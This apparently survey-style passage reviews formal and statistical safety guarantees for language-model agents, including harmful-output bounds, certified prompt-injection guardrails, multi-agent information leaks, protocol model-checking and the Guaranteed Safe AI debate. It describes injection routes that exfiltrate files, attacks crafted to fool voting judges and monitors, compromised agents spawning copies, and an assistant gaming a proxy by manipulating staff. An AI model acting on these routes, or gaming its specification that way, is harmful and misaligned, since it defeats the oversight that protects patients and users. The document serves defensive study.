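Nazeri and colleagues gave both methods a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, which paid for only 11 to 95 sampled answers per experiment. In most experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a list, so a reluctant answer that mentioned one of the words also counted. These four results used a temperature of 1, with the model choosing among its 10 or 20 most probable tokens:

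| Model and subject of the prompt | Harmful share of samples | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval | Sound lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Phi-4, explosives | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | 1 in 44 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 1 in 240 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 10% | 2.7% to 23.5% | 1 in 1.8 quadrillion |

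In the first two rows, the search proves that the model can give a harmful answer, which the samples did not reveal. In the last two, harmful answers are common, and sampling gives lower bounds millions of times higher than the search does. These higher bounds hold only with a stated confidence, whereas the search's bounds are certain. The search gives no upper bound in any of these cases, so it cannot prove that a model is safe.

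*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also adds up the probabilities of acceptable answers, which gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable one. If the search has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with 10%, the remaining 20% could be either, so the probability of an unacceptable answer is between 10% and 30%. BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished answer next, and doesn't need the model's activations.

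They tested five models with public weights and called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable answers. Of 300 prompts that tended to draw toxic replies, 142 were provably safe for the model Qwen3-4B, 54 were provably risky, and the other 104 were undecided. The model's interval was 22 percentage points wide on average. Each prompt took about two minutes, even though answers were limited to 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. The computation needed grows quickly with answer length, and an agent may generate thousands of tokens in one task.

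*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also studies rare answers, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions. This takes fewer samples than ordinary testing but produces an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues also extend their results from single prompts to a large set of prompts that combine requests for email addresses with adversarial instructions. They drew 300 prompts at random from this set. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the set have a more than 10% probability of making the model reveal an address from a leaked collection. The statistical uncertainty comes only from generalizing from the 300 prompts to the whole set, since the bound for each prompt is certain.

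### A guardrail with a certified miss rate

The clinic would want to know what share of attacks a guardrail misses when it screens incoming messages. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model instructed to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Small changes in the instructions can change what the guardrail misses, so developers tend to try many versions. Luck can then inflate the best version's score, as it can when a tester picks the best of 31 attacks.

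The simpler of the paper's two procedures, CPS, avoids this in four steps:

1. Divide a collection of attacks and harmless messages at random: 20% for writing instructions, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
2. Write 20 versions of the instructions using only the first part.
3. Run all 20 on the certification attacks and compute an upper confidence bound on each version's miss rate.
4. Discard every version whose bound exceeds the chosen limit, and keep the remaining one that lets the most harmless messages through.

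If no version passes, the procedure returns nothing. The third step includes a Bonferroni correction for trying 20 versions. The researchers accept a 10% chance of error overall, so they allow each bound only a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 10%, whether or not their errors are correlated.

The correction makes little difference when there are many attacks. On a dataset with 903 certification attacks and a limit of 10%, a single version fixed in advance could miss about 78 attacks and still pass, compared with about 67 for each of the 20 versions. A smaller dataset had 149 certification attacks, so a version could miss no more than five, and CPS certified none of the versions at the 10% limit.

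With GPT-4o mini as the guardrail, CPS certified a version at the 10% limit on the larger dataset. That version missed 6% of the test attacks and let through 84% of the harmless messages. Across two models, two datasets of prompt injections and three limits, CPS found a certifiable version in eight of twelve cases.

The second procedure, CRISP, found one in all twelve by rewriting the instructions in response to earlier results. Such rewriting would normally invalidate the bounds, because later versions depend on the certification attacks. CRISP therefore reveals as little as possible about those attacks to the search, often only that a version passed. The proof covers every sequence of answers the search could have received and divides the 10% chance of error among them.

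To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues split the larger dataset 50 ways and ran CRISP on each split. At a limit of 20%, CRISP returned nothing for one split, and the other 49 versions stayed below the limit on test attacks. At a limit of 30%, all 50 stayed below it. The guaranteed rate was only 90%, so the method appears cautious, though the 50 splits shared many of the same messages.

These guarantees assume that future attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as the attacks used for certification. They therefore don't cover new kinds of attack, a different mix of old ones, or attackers who retry or adapt.

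Jawad and colleagues tested retries separately, using up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. A version of the guardrail that CRISP had certified at 10% let through at least one variant of no more than 7% of the attacks. With one set of instructions from an ordinary optimiser, that figure reached 80% after 40 variants. The CRISP result is encouraging, but two successful attacks out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The variants also came from a fixed list, so the simulated attacker learned nothing from the guardrail's answers.

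### What the attacker can still choose

These methods treat different things as random, and each holds something fixed that an attacker might be able to change:

| Method | What is random | What stays fixed | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Whether files are sensitive and whether tools fail | The agent's recorded actions and the range for each probability | Upper |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The model's choice of words | One prompt | Lower |
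| Wadhwa and colleagues, for each prompt | The model's choice of words | One prompt | Upper and lower |
| Jawad and colleagues | Which attack arrives | The guardrail and the distribution of attacks | Upper, with stated confidence |

If a model's limit is proven for one prompt, an attacker can send a different prompt. Jawad and colleagues tested a guardrail that was set to always give the same answer to the same message, so an attacker who finds one message it misses can keep resending that message.

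For their monitor, Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the policy and the tools' failure rates but can't change those rates. This is reasonable if the classifier reads only trusted text or is robust to every change an attacker could make. The researchers test neither condition. In the example with two files, suppose an injection gets the agent to reformat file A so that the redaction tool recognises nothing in it. The tool's failure rate then rises from 10% to 100%, and the bound on the leak from 30% to 100%.

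A probability can hold whatever an attacker does if the defender controls the randomness. If the harness picks a four-digit code at random and keeps it secret, any guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and ten guesses together have at most a 10 in 10,000 chance. A classifier's error rate doesn't give the same guarantee, because training has already fixed which inputs the classifier gets wrong, and an attacker can search for them.

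## When separately safe agents are combined

Suppose the dental clinic splits its email assistant into two agents to make it safer. The records agent can read patients' records but has no tool for sending anything outside the clinic. The mail agent can write to anybody but can't open patients' records. The two coordinate through a shared notebook. The records agent writes in it, "Ms B, root canal, needs a long slot on Tuesday." When the mail agent tells a dental laboratory about Tuesday's appointments, it copies the note into its message.

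Both agents followed their own rules, but together they disclosed a patient's treatment to an outsider. Neither could have leaked anything alone, because the records agent can't send messages and the mail agent has no private data to send. Passing any number of separate tests is therefore no evidence that the pair is safe.

The clinic never decided whether the notebook was private or public. If it is private, the mail agent must not write to outsiders after reading it. If it is public, the records agent must not put patients' details in it. Either rule would have stopped this leak, and labels like those in FIDES could enforce either one if the notebook stores each note's label with its text.

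Real software fails in the same way. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Snyk in which an agent used two tool servers, one that fetched web pages and one that converted files to plain text. An instruction hidden on a web page led the agent to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out through the first. Both servers worked correctly, so hardening either one would not have removed the route between them.

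### Secure parts that leak together

Noninterference requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secrets. Two systems can each meet this requirement but fail it when connected, even if their labels are consistent. Daryl McCullough showed this for systems that behave partly at random, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988).

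A small example shows how it can happen. Program A receives confidential case notes and exchanges private messages with program B. To hide how many notes arrive, A also sends B a random number of empty messages, equally likely to be odd or even. In the evening it publishes one word, "odd" or "even", for the total number of private messages it has sent and received. An outsider learns nothing from that word, because A's random number makes both words equally likely whatever A received. B works the same way but gets no case notes. If N notes arrive, A sends a messages to B, and B sends b messages to A, then

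> A publishes whether N + a + b is odd or even;
> B publishes whether a + b is odd or even.

If the two words differ, N is odd. Each program satisfies noninterference exactly, and both treat the line between them as private, but together they reveal one bit about the case notes. A's random number hides the notes only if nobody publishes anything else that depends on that number, and B does. B's own random number should have hidden this dependence, but B sends its messages to A, which includes them in A's total, so the noise cancels.

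The leak needs traffic in both directions. If B sent its empty messages to an archive instead, A would publish the parity of N + a and B the parity of a + b, and an outsider couldn't learn anything about N. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved the general result McCullough had conjectured, that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, but agents that hold a conversation have feedback almost by definition. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

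Researchers responded with stronger properties. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which of them survive which connections. In this table, a history is a complete record of what goes in and out of a system, and each system is connected to another with the same property:

| Property | What it requires | Survives one-way connection | Survives two-way connection |
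|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninterference | Whatever outsiders see could also have occurred with different private inputs | Yes | Not in general |
| Noninference | Every possible history is still possible after removing all private activity | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictiveness | At every moment, one more private input leaves outsiders' possible future observations unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Any possible public activity can occur alongside any possible private activity | Yes | Yes |

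Program A satisfies the property in the first row but not restrictiveness. If a case note arrives after A has sent its last empty message, the note changes the word that A will publish. McCullough proposed restrictiveness, and *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) states that connecting restrictive systems forms a restrictive system. Brackin, Foley and colleagues based a design toolkit for the US Air Force on restrictiveness because engineers could then verify components one at a time (*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, 1996).

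The other two composable properties have drawbacks. Separability also forbids public activity from influencing private activity, so a patient's email could never change her record. Noninference is too weak in some cases because, as McLean points out, it lets added private input influence public output.

McLean also explains why ordinary engineering theorems about composition don't apply here. Those theorems cover properties of single histories, such as "the agent never emails a stranger", which anyone can check by reading one log. Noninterference is a property of the whole set of possible histories, because it requires that something else could have happened, so a system can lose it when some of those histories are removed. For example, if a programmer makes A send exactly two empty messages every day, A does nothing that it couldn't have done before, but its published word now depends directly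 on how many private messages it received. Developers who switch off a model's randomness to make tests repeatable could lose a secrecy property in the same way.

### An audit of 197 works

Few experiments on agents are designed to find out whether combining them caused the failure. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review from September, covers 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. The review distinguishes four ways in which interaction can contribute to a failure:

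| Role of interaction | Example at the clinic | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited: interaction makes little difference | A hostile email fools the mail agent as often when it works alone | Run the same attack on a single agent |
| Amplified: interaction makes a possible failure worse | The mail agent copies the hostile instruction into the notebook, and other agents follow it too | Run the same attack on a single agent and compare frequency or damage |
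| Composition-induced: the failure appears only in combination | The records agent and the mail agent leak a diagnosis | Remove the notebook, or test each part separately |
| Structurally multi-agent: the property itself concerns a group | Two agents secretly coordinate to outvote a third | Keep the group and vary the relation, such as who can message whom |

The main contribution of 44 of the works is a security evaluation. Twenty-one of these study at least one inherited or amplified effect, so a comparison with a single agent is possible, but only six make it. Thirty-six study effects without a meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of those include a comparison that focuses on the relation between agents. (The two groups add up to 57, so at least 13 works are in both.)

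Without the single-agent comparison, a reader can't tell what to fix. If an attack succeeds against the clinic's pair of agents in 60% of runs and against one agent in 58%, the clinic should look for a better model or a stricter harness. If the rate for one agent is only 5%, the clinic should change how the agents work together. The other 15 of the 21 studies show that an attack worked on a multi-agent system but don't distinguish between these cases.

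A fair comparison can be hard to arrange because replacing the clinic's two agents with one gives that agent both the records and the mail tool, which changes the permissions as well as the number of agents. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that change with it. They give a good example of a controlled test, in which researchers split attacks into fragments and tried the fragments separately and then together. This isolates the effect of combining them.

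Attack success rates are also hard to compare across multi-agent studies, because the studies count different events. Thirteen of the 44 works calculate such a rate. Suppose a red team attacks a system of five agents 100 times, and the agents exchange 20 messages in each run. In 60 runs, the red team takes over exactly one agent, which then sends one harmful message. The success rate is 60% per run, 12% per agent and 3% per message. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to include the unit in the name of the measure and to report a rate for each stage of an attack. A single overall rate treats an attack that failed at the first agent the same as one that spread to four agents and failed at the fifth.

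Detailed logs are of limited help in explaining a failure. Twenty of the works record everything the agents did, but according to the audit, only one of those includes an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph doesn't prove what caused the failure. To establish that a note in the notebook caused the leak, the clinic would have to replay the run without the note and repeat both versions often enough to rule out chance.

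In 42 of the 44 works in the audit, the same agents take part from beginning to end. The other two allow a limited number of new agents under one administrator. Companies are building systems in which agents hire other companies' agents or start copies of themselves, but the evaluations provide little evidence about how such newcomers gain trust or have their access removed afterwards.

These counts depend on how the team classified each work, and another team might classify a few differently. However, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found a similar gap earlier, using a different method. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of the system under threat and how slowly the threat develops. The six cells for slow threats to groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance make up 21% of the grid but received 6.3%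 of the entries. No benchmark in the survey tested threats that build up across sessions. Chu did all the sorting, and no second person checked it.

Weaker evidence suggests that official guidance has similar gaps. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and found that unpredictable agent behaviour got the least attention. However, the threats came from a list generated by a language model and initially reviewed by one certified specialist, so the ranking partly reflects which threats the model generated.

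### A million communication patterns

Testing every arrangement is not a practical alternative. Five agents that can each message the other four have 20 one-way links. During a task, each link is either used or not, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of use. At one test a minute, trying each pattern once would take two years, even without varying what the messages contain. Ten agents have 90 links and about 10²⁷ patterns.

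If the five agents were interchangeable, many patterns would be equivalent and only 9,608 would remain. But systems usually have several agents because the agents differ in security, so a message from the records agent to the mail agent is not equivalent to one in the other direction.

Order matters too. The diagnosis can leak only if the records agent writes it in the notebook before the mail agent reads the notebook for the last time. If a task has ten rounds and any of the 2²⁰ patterns can occur in each, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰.

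Software testers commonly reduce such numbers by covering all small combinations instead of all combinations. Eight well-chosen patterns are enough to test every pair of the 20 links in all four states (both used, neither used, and each used without the other). This would catch a leak that needs only two links. It could miss one in which a hostile email passes from an intake agent through an assistant and a scheduler to the mail agent, since that route needs three particular links at once. Attacks often take long routes. Yang and colleagues trace one in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email, and each handoff looks valid to the receiving agent.

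Restricting the links between agents works better than testing them all. If the harness permits messages only along a fixed chain of five agents, there are four links and 16 patterns, and the clinic could test each pattern thousands of times. The restriction only works if the harness controls every channel, including shared files and public websites. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to have no links to each other.

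### Five voters

Another popular remedy is redundancy. The clinic could have five agents judge each outgoing message and send it only if at least three approve. If each judge wrongly approves a bad message 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

> 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Five mediocre judges would make one good one. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the clinic has paid for five judges and got one.

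Even partial correlation removes much of the benefit. Suppose that all five judges give the same verdict for a shared reason on 20% of messages and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong about 2.7% of the time, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.2. Under the beta-binomial model from the discussion of benchmark templates, with the same correlation, the majority is wrong 4.8% of the time. The clinic therefore can't work out the majority's error rate from the individual error rates and the correlation between pairs, and has to measure it directly.

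A majority can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose one in six bad messages fools exactly three of the five judges, with the errors spread evenly among them, and the rest fool none. Each judge then misses 10% of bad messages, but the majority misses 16.7%, the worst possible result for five judges with that error rate. This pattern would be unlikely in ordinary use, but an attacker who needs three votes has a reason to write messages that fool exactly three judges.

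Yang and colleagues list several reasons why agents' errors might be correlated: shared models, prompts, search tools and poisoned sources, and secret coordination between compromised agents. Discussion before the vote can increase the correlation, because one persuasive agent can change the others' minds. In one study they cite, reports that were each true led a group to a false conclusion. The same injection may also fool every judge built on the same model, in which case the 10% error rate doesn't apply, because it was measured on ordinary bad messages.

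Engineers of distributed databases have a stricter theory for groups in which some members send false messages. A Byzantine fault is one in which a member may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. The classical result is that a group of n members can tolerate f such faults only if n is greater than 3f. A member can wait for only n − f replies before acting, because the f faulty members may never answer. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. If that overlap is larger than f, which requires n to be greater than 3f, it contains at least one non-faulty member, which won't support two conflicting decisions. With seven members and two faults, any two sets of five share at least three members, so at least one is non-faulty. With three faults, two sets of four may share only one member, which may be faulty and support conflicting decisions.

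This theorem is a real guarantee, but its premises are difficult to meet with language models:

- At most f members are faulty. Seven agents that run on one model may all fall for the same email, which makes f equal to seven.
- Everybody knows who the members are. Two compromised agents in a group of seven are tolerable, but if one of them starts a copy of itself, there are three in a group of eight, which is too many.
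- Honest members follow the protocol exactly. A language model with no attacker anywhere near it may still misread an instruction.

Even when the premises hold, the theorem ensures only that the honest members agree, and their decision can still be wrong. For example, if they all mistake a forged invoice for a real one, they will agree to pay it.

Some researchers are trying to adapt certified robustness, which comes from work on image classifiers, to multi-agent systems. A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. Randomized smoothing, one way to get such a certificate, runs the system on many randomly altered versions of the input and takes the most common answer. Yang and colleagues mention it among a few emerging defences for multi-agent systems.

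A certificate for agents could work as follows. Suppose twenty agents send reports to a program that decides whether to make a payment. The program runs a model many times, each time on three reports picked at random, and takes the most common decision. One corrupted report appears in 15% of the draws, so it can change at most 15% of the decisions. If "refuse" would win more than 65% of the draws without the attack, it remains the most common decision under attack. With two corrupted reports the threshold rises to about 78%, and with three to about 90%. With four, more than half of the draws contain a corrupted report, so even a unanimous decision can't be certified.

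The argument holds whatever the corrupted report contains, which makes it stronger than a test. But it holds only if the corruption stays in one report. If the compromised agent could write in a notebook that the other 19 read before reporting, all 20 reports might be corrupted. Certificates like this are therefore more useful for agents that work in isolation than for agents that work as a team.

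### What a compositional guarantee needs

A compositional guarantee lets the clinic derive a fact about the whole system from facts about its parts. To state one, the clinic needs a common language for describing properties, an attacker model that covers the connections between the parts, and a theorem that shows how the parts' properties combine into a property of the whole system.

The language must describe what each agent assumes as well as what it guarantees. For the notebook, the clinic could treat it as a public place and write two conditions:

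If the notebook has held only public text so far, the records agent adds only public text, and the mail agent adds and sends only public text.

Although each agent's promise depends on the other's good behaviour, we can avoid circular reasoning by going through the run one step at a time. The notebook starts empty, and as long as it has held only public text so far, whichever agent acts next keeps it that way. If those two agents are the only ones that can write to the notebook, private text never enters it and the mail agent never sends any.

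The argument works because each condition concerns a single run, and any violation happens at a definite step. Martin Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a general composition principle for properties of single runs, but McLean showed that it doesn't directly cover noninterference and similar properties. A designer who wants composable guarantees therefore has good reason to enforce label rules like those of FIDES, which a monitor can check on every action, even though they don't rule out every indirect leak.

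The attacker model has to specify which agents might be hostile. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker: those who control outside content, users of the system, those who control one or more agents, and those who control shared infrastructure such as the notebook or the message router. The mail agent is part of the records agent's environment. If a hostile email can take over the mail agent, a guarantee about the records agent must hold for anything the mail agent might write. A proof that assumes the mail agent behaves as intended does not cover this case.

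Composition theorems can also handle probabilities, since the sum of the agents' failure rates is an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate. But each rate must hold for the inputs that the other agents actually send. A rate measured on last spring's patient email doesn't qualify for the scheduling agent, because that agent reads notes from another model. Changing that model also changes the notes, so the scheduling agent's failure rate may change even if the agent itself stays the same.

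Some systems already enforce conditions between agents. Yang and colleagues describe Maris, which puts reference monitors on the message and tool flows that developers have declared and assumes that all relevant flows pass through them. A complete guarantee would also cover what happens after a failure. Disconnecting a hijacked agent doesn't erase what it wrote in the notebook, cancel the passwords it passed on or stop the copies it started. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test this kind of recovery less directly than prevention.

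### Model-checking MCP and A2A

The most concrete progress concerns the protocols agents use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents use tools on other companies' servers, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) standardises how agents hand tasks to one another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025), a survey of MCP security, described formal verification in this area as a largely open problem. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (February 2026) found that none of the MCP studies it reviewed had a fully formal threat model.

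In March, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, proposed 11 principles for agent protocols and wrote them in TLA⁺, a mathematical language for describing systems that change step by step. One principle is that delegation must not widen authority:

> what A delegates to B ⊆ what A was originally allowed to do.

Another principle is that closing a session must cancel its credentials. A program called a model checker then checks every state the protocol can reach, up to a size limit. If a state breaks a principle, the checker prints the steps that led to it.

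The March paper also tested real software and combinations of protocols. Zheng and colleagues enlarged the work in June, from 42 software tests to 80 and from five combinations to eight. They ran 11 checks on the specifications of MCP, A2A and three other protocols:

| Check | Protocols that passed | Protocols that failed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages have a well-defined format | 4 | 1 | 0 |
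| Sessions open and close properly | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Agents' identities are verifiable | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agents can't forge their declared abilities | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials and registries stay valid | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Delegation never widens authority | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Outside text can't take control | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitive actions need explicit consent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Every action leaves an audit record | 0 | 5 | 0 |
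| Errors lead to the safest behaviour | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Security survives combination | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The ten passes are all that the researchers verified, and they all concern basic infrastructure: formats, sessions, identities and declared abilities. A2A has four passes and MCP has none. No protocol passed any check on what agents may do with one another's messages, and the clinic's problems are of this kind.

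A pass also does not prove that a property holds in systems larger than the one modelled. The A2A model had at most four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and every run stopped after 12 operations. A failure found within these limits is also possible in a larger system, but Zheng and Zhang warn that finding none guarantees nothing beyond them. Verdicts depend on the version of the specification and on how the researchers modelled it. In March they wrote that no protocol cryptographically bound an agent's declared abilities to that agent, but A2A passed the corresponding check in June.

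Many of the failures mean that a specification has no rule on the subject. For example, A2A doesn't limit how widely an agent may pass on its powers, so a formal model that includes a dishonest agent will easily produce a case in which an agent passes on too much. A company could add the missing limit in its own harness. By contrast, the MCP specification does require servers to sanitise the output of tools, and Zheng and colleagues found that the reference software broke this rule by letting five test injections through unchanged. The formal model doesn't cover whether those injections would fool a particular language model.

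Zheng and colleagues also built eight models that combine protocols in pairs, including MCP with itself, and checked 43 security requirements on them, of which 30 failed. Twelve of the 43 were controls, such as a check that the bridge between two protocols doesn't add permissions of its own. If all 12 controls passed, 30 of the other 31 requirements failed. In one failure, hostile text from an MCP tool reaches an A2A agent through the bridge and gives the agent more authority than it was granted, without leaving a complete audit trail. The researchers found that no protocol assigns responsibility for securing such bridges.

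*A2ABreak* (September 2026) uses state machines to analyse the A2A specification. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to a general proof. It studies four protocols that let agents buy things, including x402, which reportedly handled more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. It uses Tamarin, a tool that can prove a property for any number of simultaneous sessions, and assumes an attacker who can intercept, change and replay messages on untrusted channels but can't break the encryption.

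Jiang and colleagues don't trust the agent either. It may choose the wrong service, repeat a request or change the amount. Their proof doesn't depend on whether an injection or an honest mistake caused the error, so they don't have to model the language model's behaviour. They ask whether the protocol keeps the payment and the delivery within what the user authorised, whichever requests the agent makes that the protocol accepts.

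Most of the properties require an effect to have an earlier cause. For example, if a shop delivers a service, somebody must already have settled a payment for that same service. Other properties forbid using one authorisation for two payments. Before accepting a proof, the researchers check that the model can complete an ordinary purchase, since a protocol that blocked every purchase would satisfy these properties trivially.

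The team examined 86 cases and reported 40 as previously undocumented inconsistencies. The other 46 reproduced known problems or were used to calibrate the method. In many cases, each step is valid by itself but the combined result is not what the user authorised, as with the clinic's two agents and their notebook. For each violation they kept, Jiang and colleagues added the smallest missing condition to the model and proved that the property then held. Those proofs apply to the repaired models, so users will benefit only if the protocols' developers adopt the repairs and the software implements them correctly.

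## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

The proofs described so far cover a monitor, a filter or a protocol, but not how an agent's actions affect people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about those effects. It is a position paper with 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It argues that developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, with numerical limits on the risk of harm.

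### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The AI can remain a black box because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

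Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
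| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No numerical guarantee | 4: automated red teaming | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

On the verifier's scale, a red team's improvised messages are at level 1 and a fixed benchmark is at level 2. BEAVER, which tracks how much probability it has not yet explored, fits level 8, the lowest level that Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong. Each of BEAVER's bounds covers only one prompt, but this does not lower its level because the scale measures only how rigorous a guarantee is.

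### The three parts at the dental clinic

The clinic's rule about registered addresses concerns only what its software sends, so it needs hardly any model of the outside world. But patients care about the outcome, that nobody learns of their treatment without permission. If Ms B's registered address is a family account that her son also reads, he can learn of her treatment even when the software follows the rule.

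A guarantee about the outcome would need:

- a world model of who reads which account, how often the patient register is out of date, how staff respond to the assistant and what attackers can send;
- a specification, for example that there is at most a 1% chance per year that the clinic's email reveals a diagnosis to an unauthorised person;
- a verifier that checks each outgoing message against both and holds back any message it can't approve.

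Some critics read the proposal as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme based on these ideas, replied to one of them that the approach relies on a quantifiable bound, not a failure rate of zero. The bound can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

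> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the clinic's world model is wrong about one message in 100,000, then at a thousand messages a day the bound is 99% for one day but only 2.6% for a year. To get 99% for a year, the clinic would need an error rate below about one in 36 million. Showing this from observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 109 million messages without an error, or 300 years of the clinic's mail. The true risk may be lower than the bound suggests, because many modelling errors would do no harm. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty in measuring very low failure rates in aircraft software.

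Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, checking incoming data against the world model, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if the data don't match it. Shorter periods alone don't help, because 365 daily bounds of 99% multiply to the same 2.6%. The monitoring helps if it detects errors before they cause harm.

### Can a world model be both sound and useful?

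Critics doubt that anyone can model the harms that matter most. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a DNA sequence is below a limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists still don't know what all human DNA does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple bacterial cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of the cells it meets.

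Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50. This is imprecise, but if it is true, conclusions drawn from it are true as well. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, by listing what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier would then have to show that the specification holds for all of these possibilities.

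The clinic's proof already allows attackers to send any text, but it can't make such a broad assumption about the receptionist. If the model allows her to do anything, she might email a patient's record to a stranger, and the clinic can't prove that no record leaks. To prove anything useful, the clinic has to rule out some of her behaviour in the model. It might assume that she never changes a registered address just because the assistant asks her to, but a persuasive assistant could make that assumption false.

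This is the main point in dispute. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that a model can be sound and still rule out enough to be useful. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. Both sides can be right about different systems. Sound models are practical when a system can stay safe whatever people do, as with the address rule, but nobody has shown how to build a sound model when safety depends on people not being manipulated.

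In the same discussion, another co-author defends a similar DNA example from earlier work, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the synthesis machine would provably refuse all others. This is far more feasible than predicting what a new sequence does to a human body. But the agent in the 2024 paper is supposed to judge new sequences, which a list doesn't help with, and the board could mistakenly permit a harmful sequence.

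Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity would have to make complicated plans that work reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan. An accurate model might also be impossible for people to understand, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against ease of understanding.

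Their better argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can read the clinic's assumption about the receptionist and reject it. Testing uses the real system, so it can reveal an effect that nobody thought to model. The paper recommends using both.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring would be pointless if developers had a real guarantee. But a guarantee that depends on a world model is only as reliable as that model, so developers have reason to keep checking it. His objection is to the word "guaranteed", which many readers will take to mean something stronger than that.

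### Harm is hard to specify

To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would first have to define harmful advice. This is difficult because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Misinformation is just as difficult to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

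Developers can use a proxy that is easier to measure, as the clinic does when it uses the registered address to represent the right person. Proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises against them (Goodhart's law). An assistant rewarded for every completed request might learn to persuade the receptionist to register new addresses. Every message would then comply with the specification, even those sent to the wrong people.

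Learning the specification from examples of human choices also has problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most such data fit many different sets of preferences, no matter how much is collected, and that people usually can't interpret what the system has learned.

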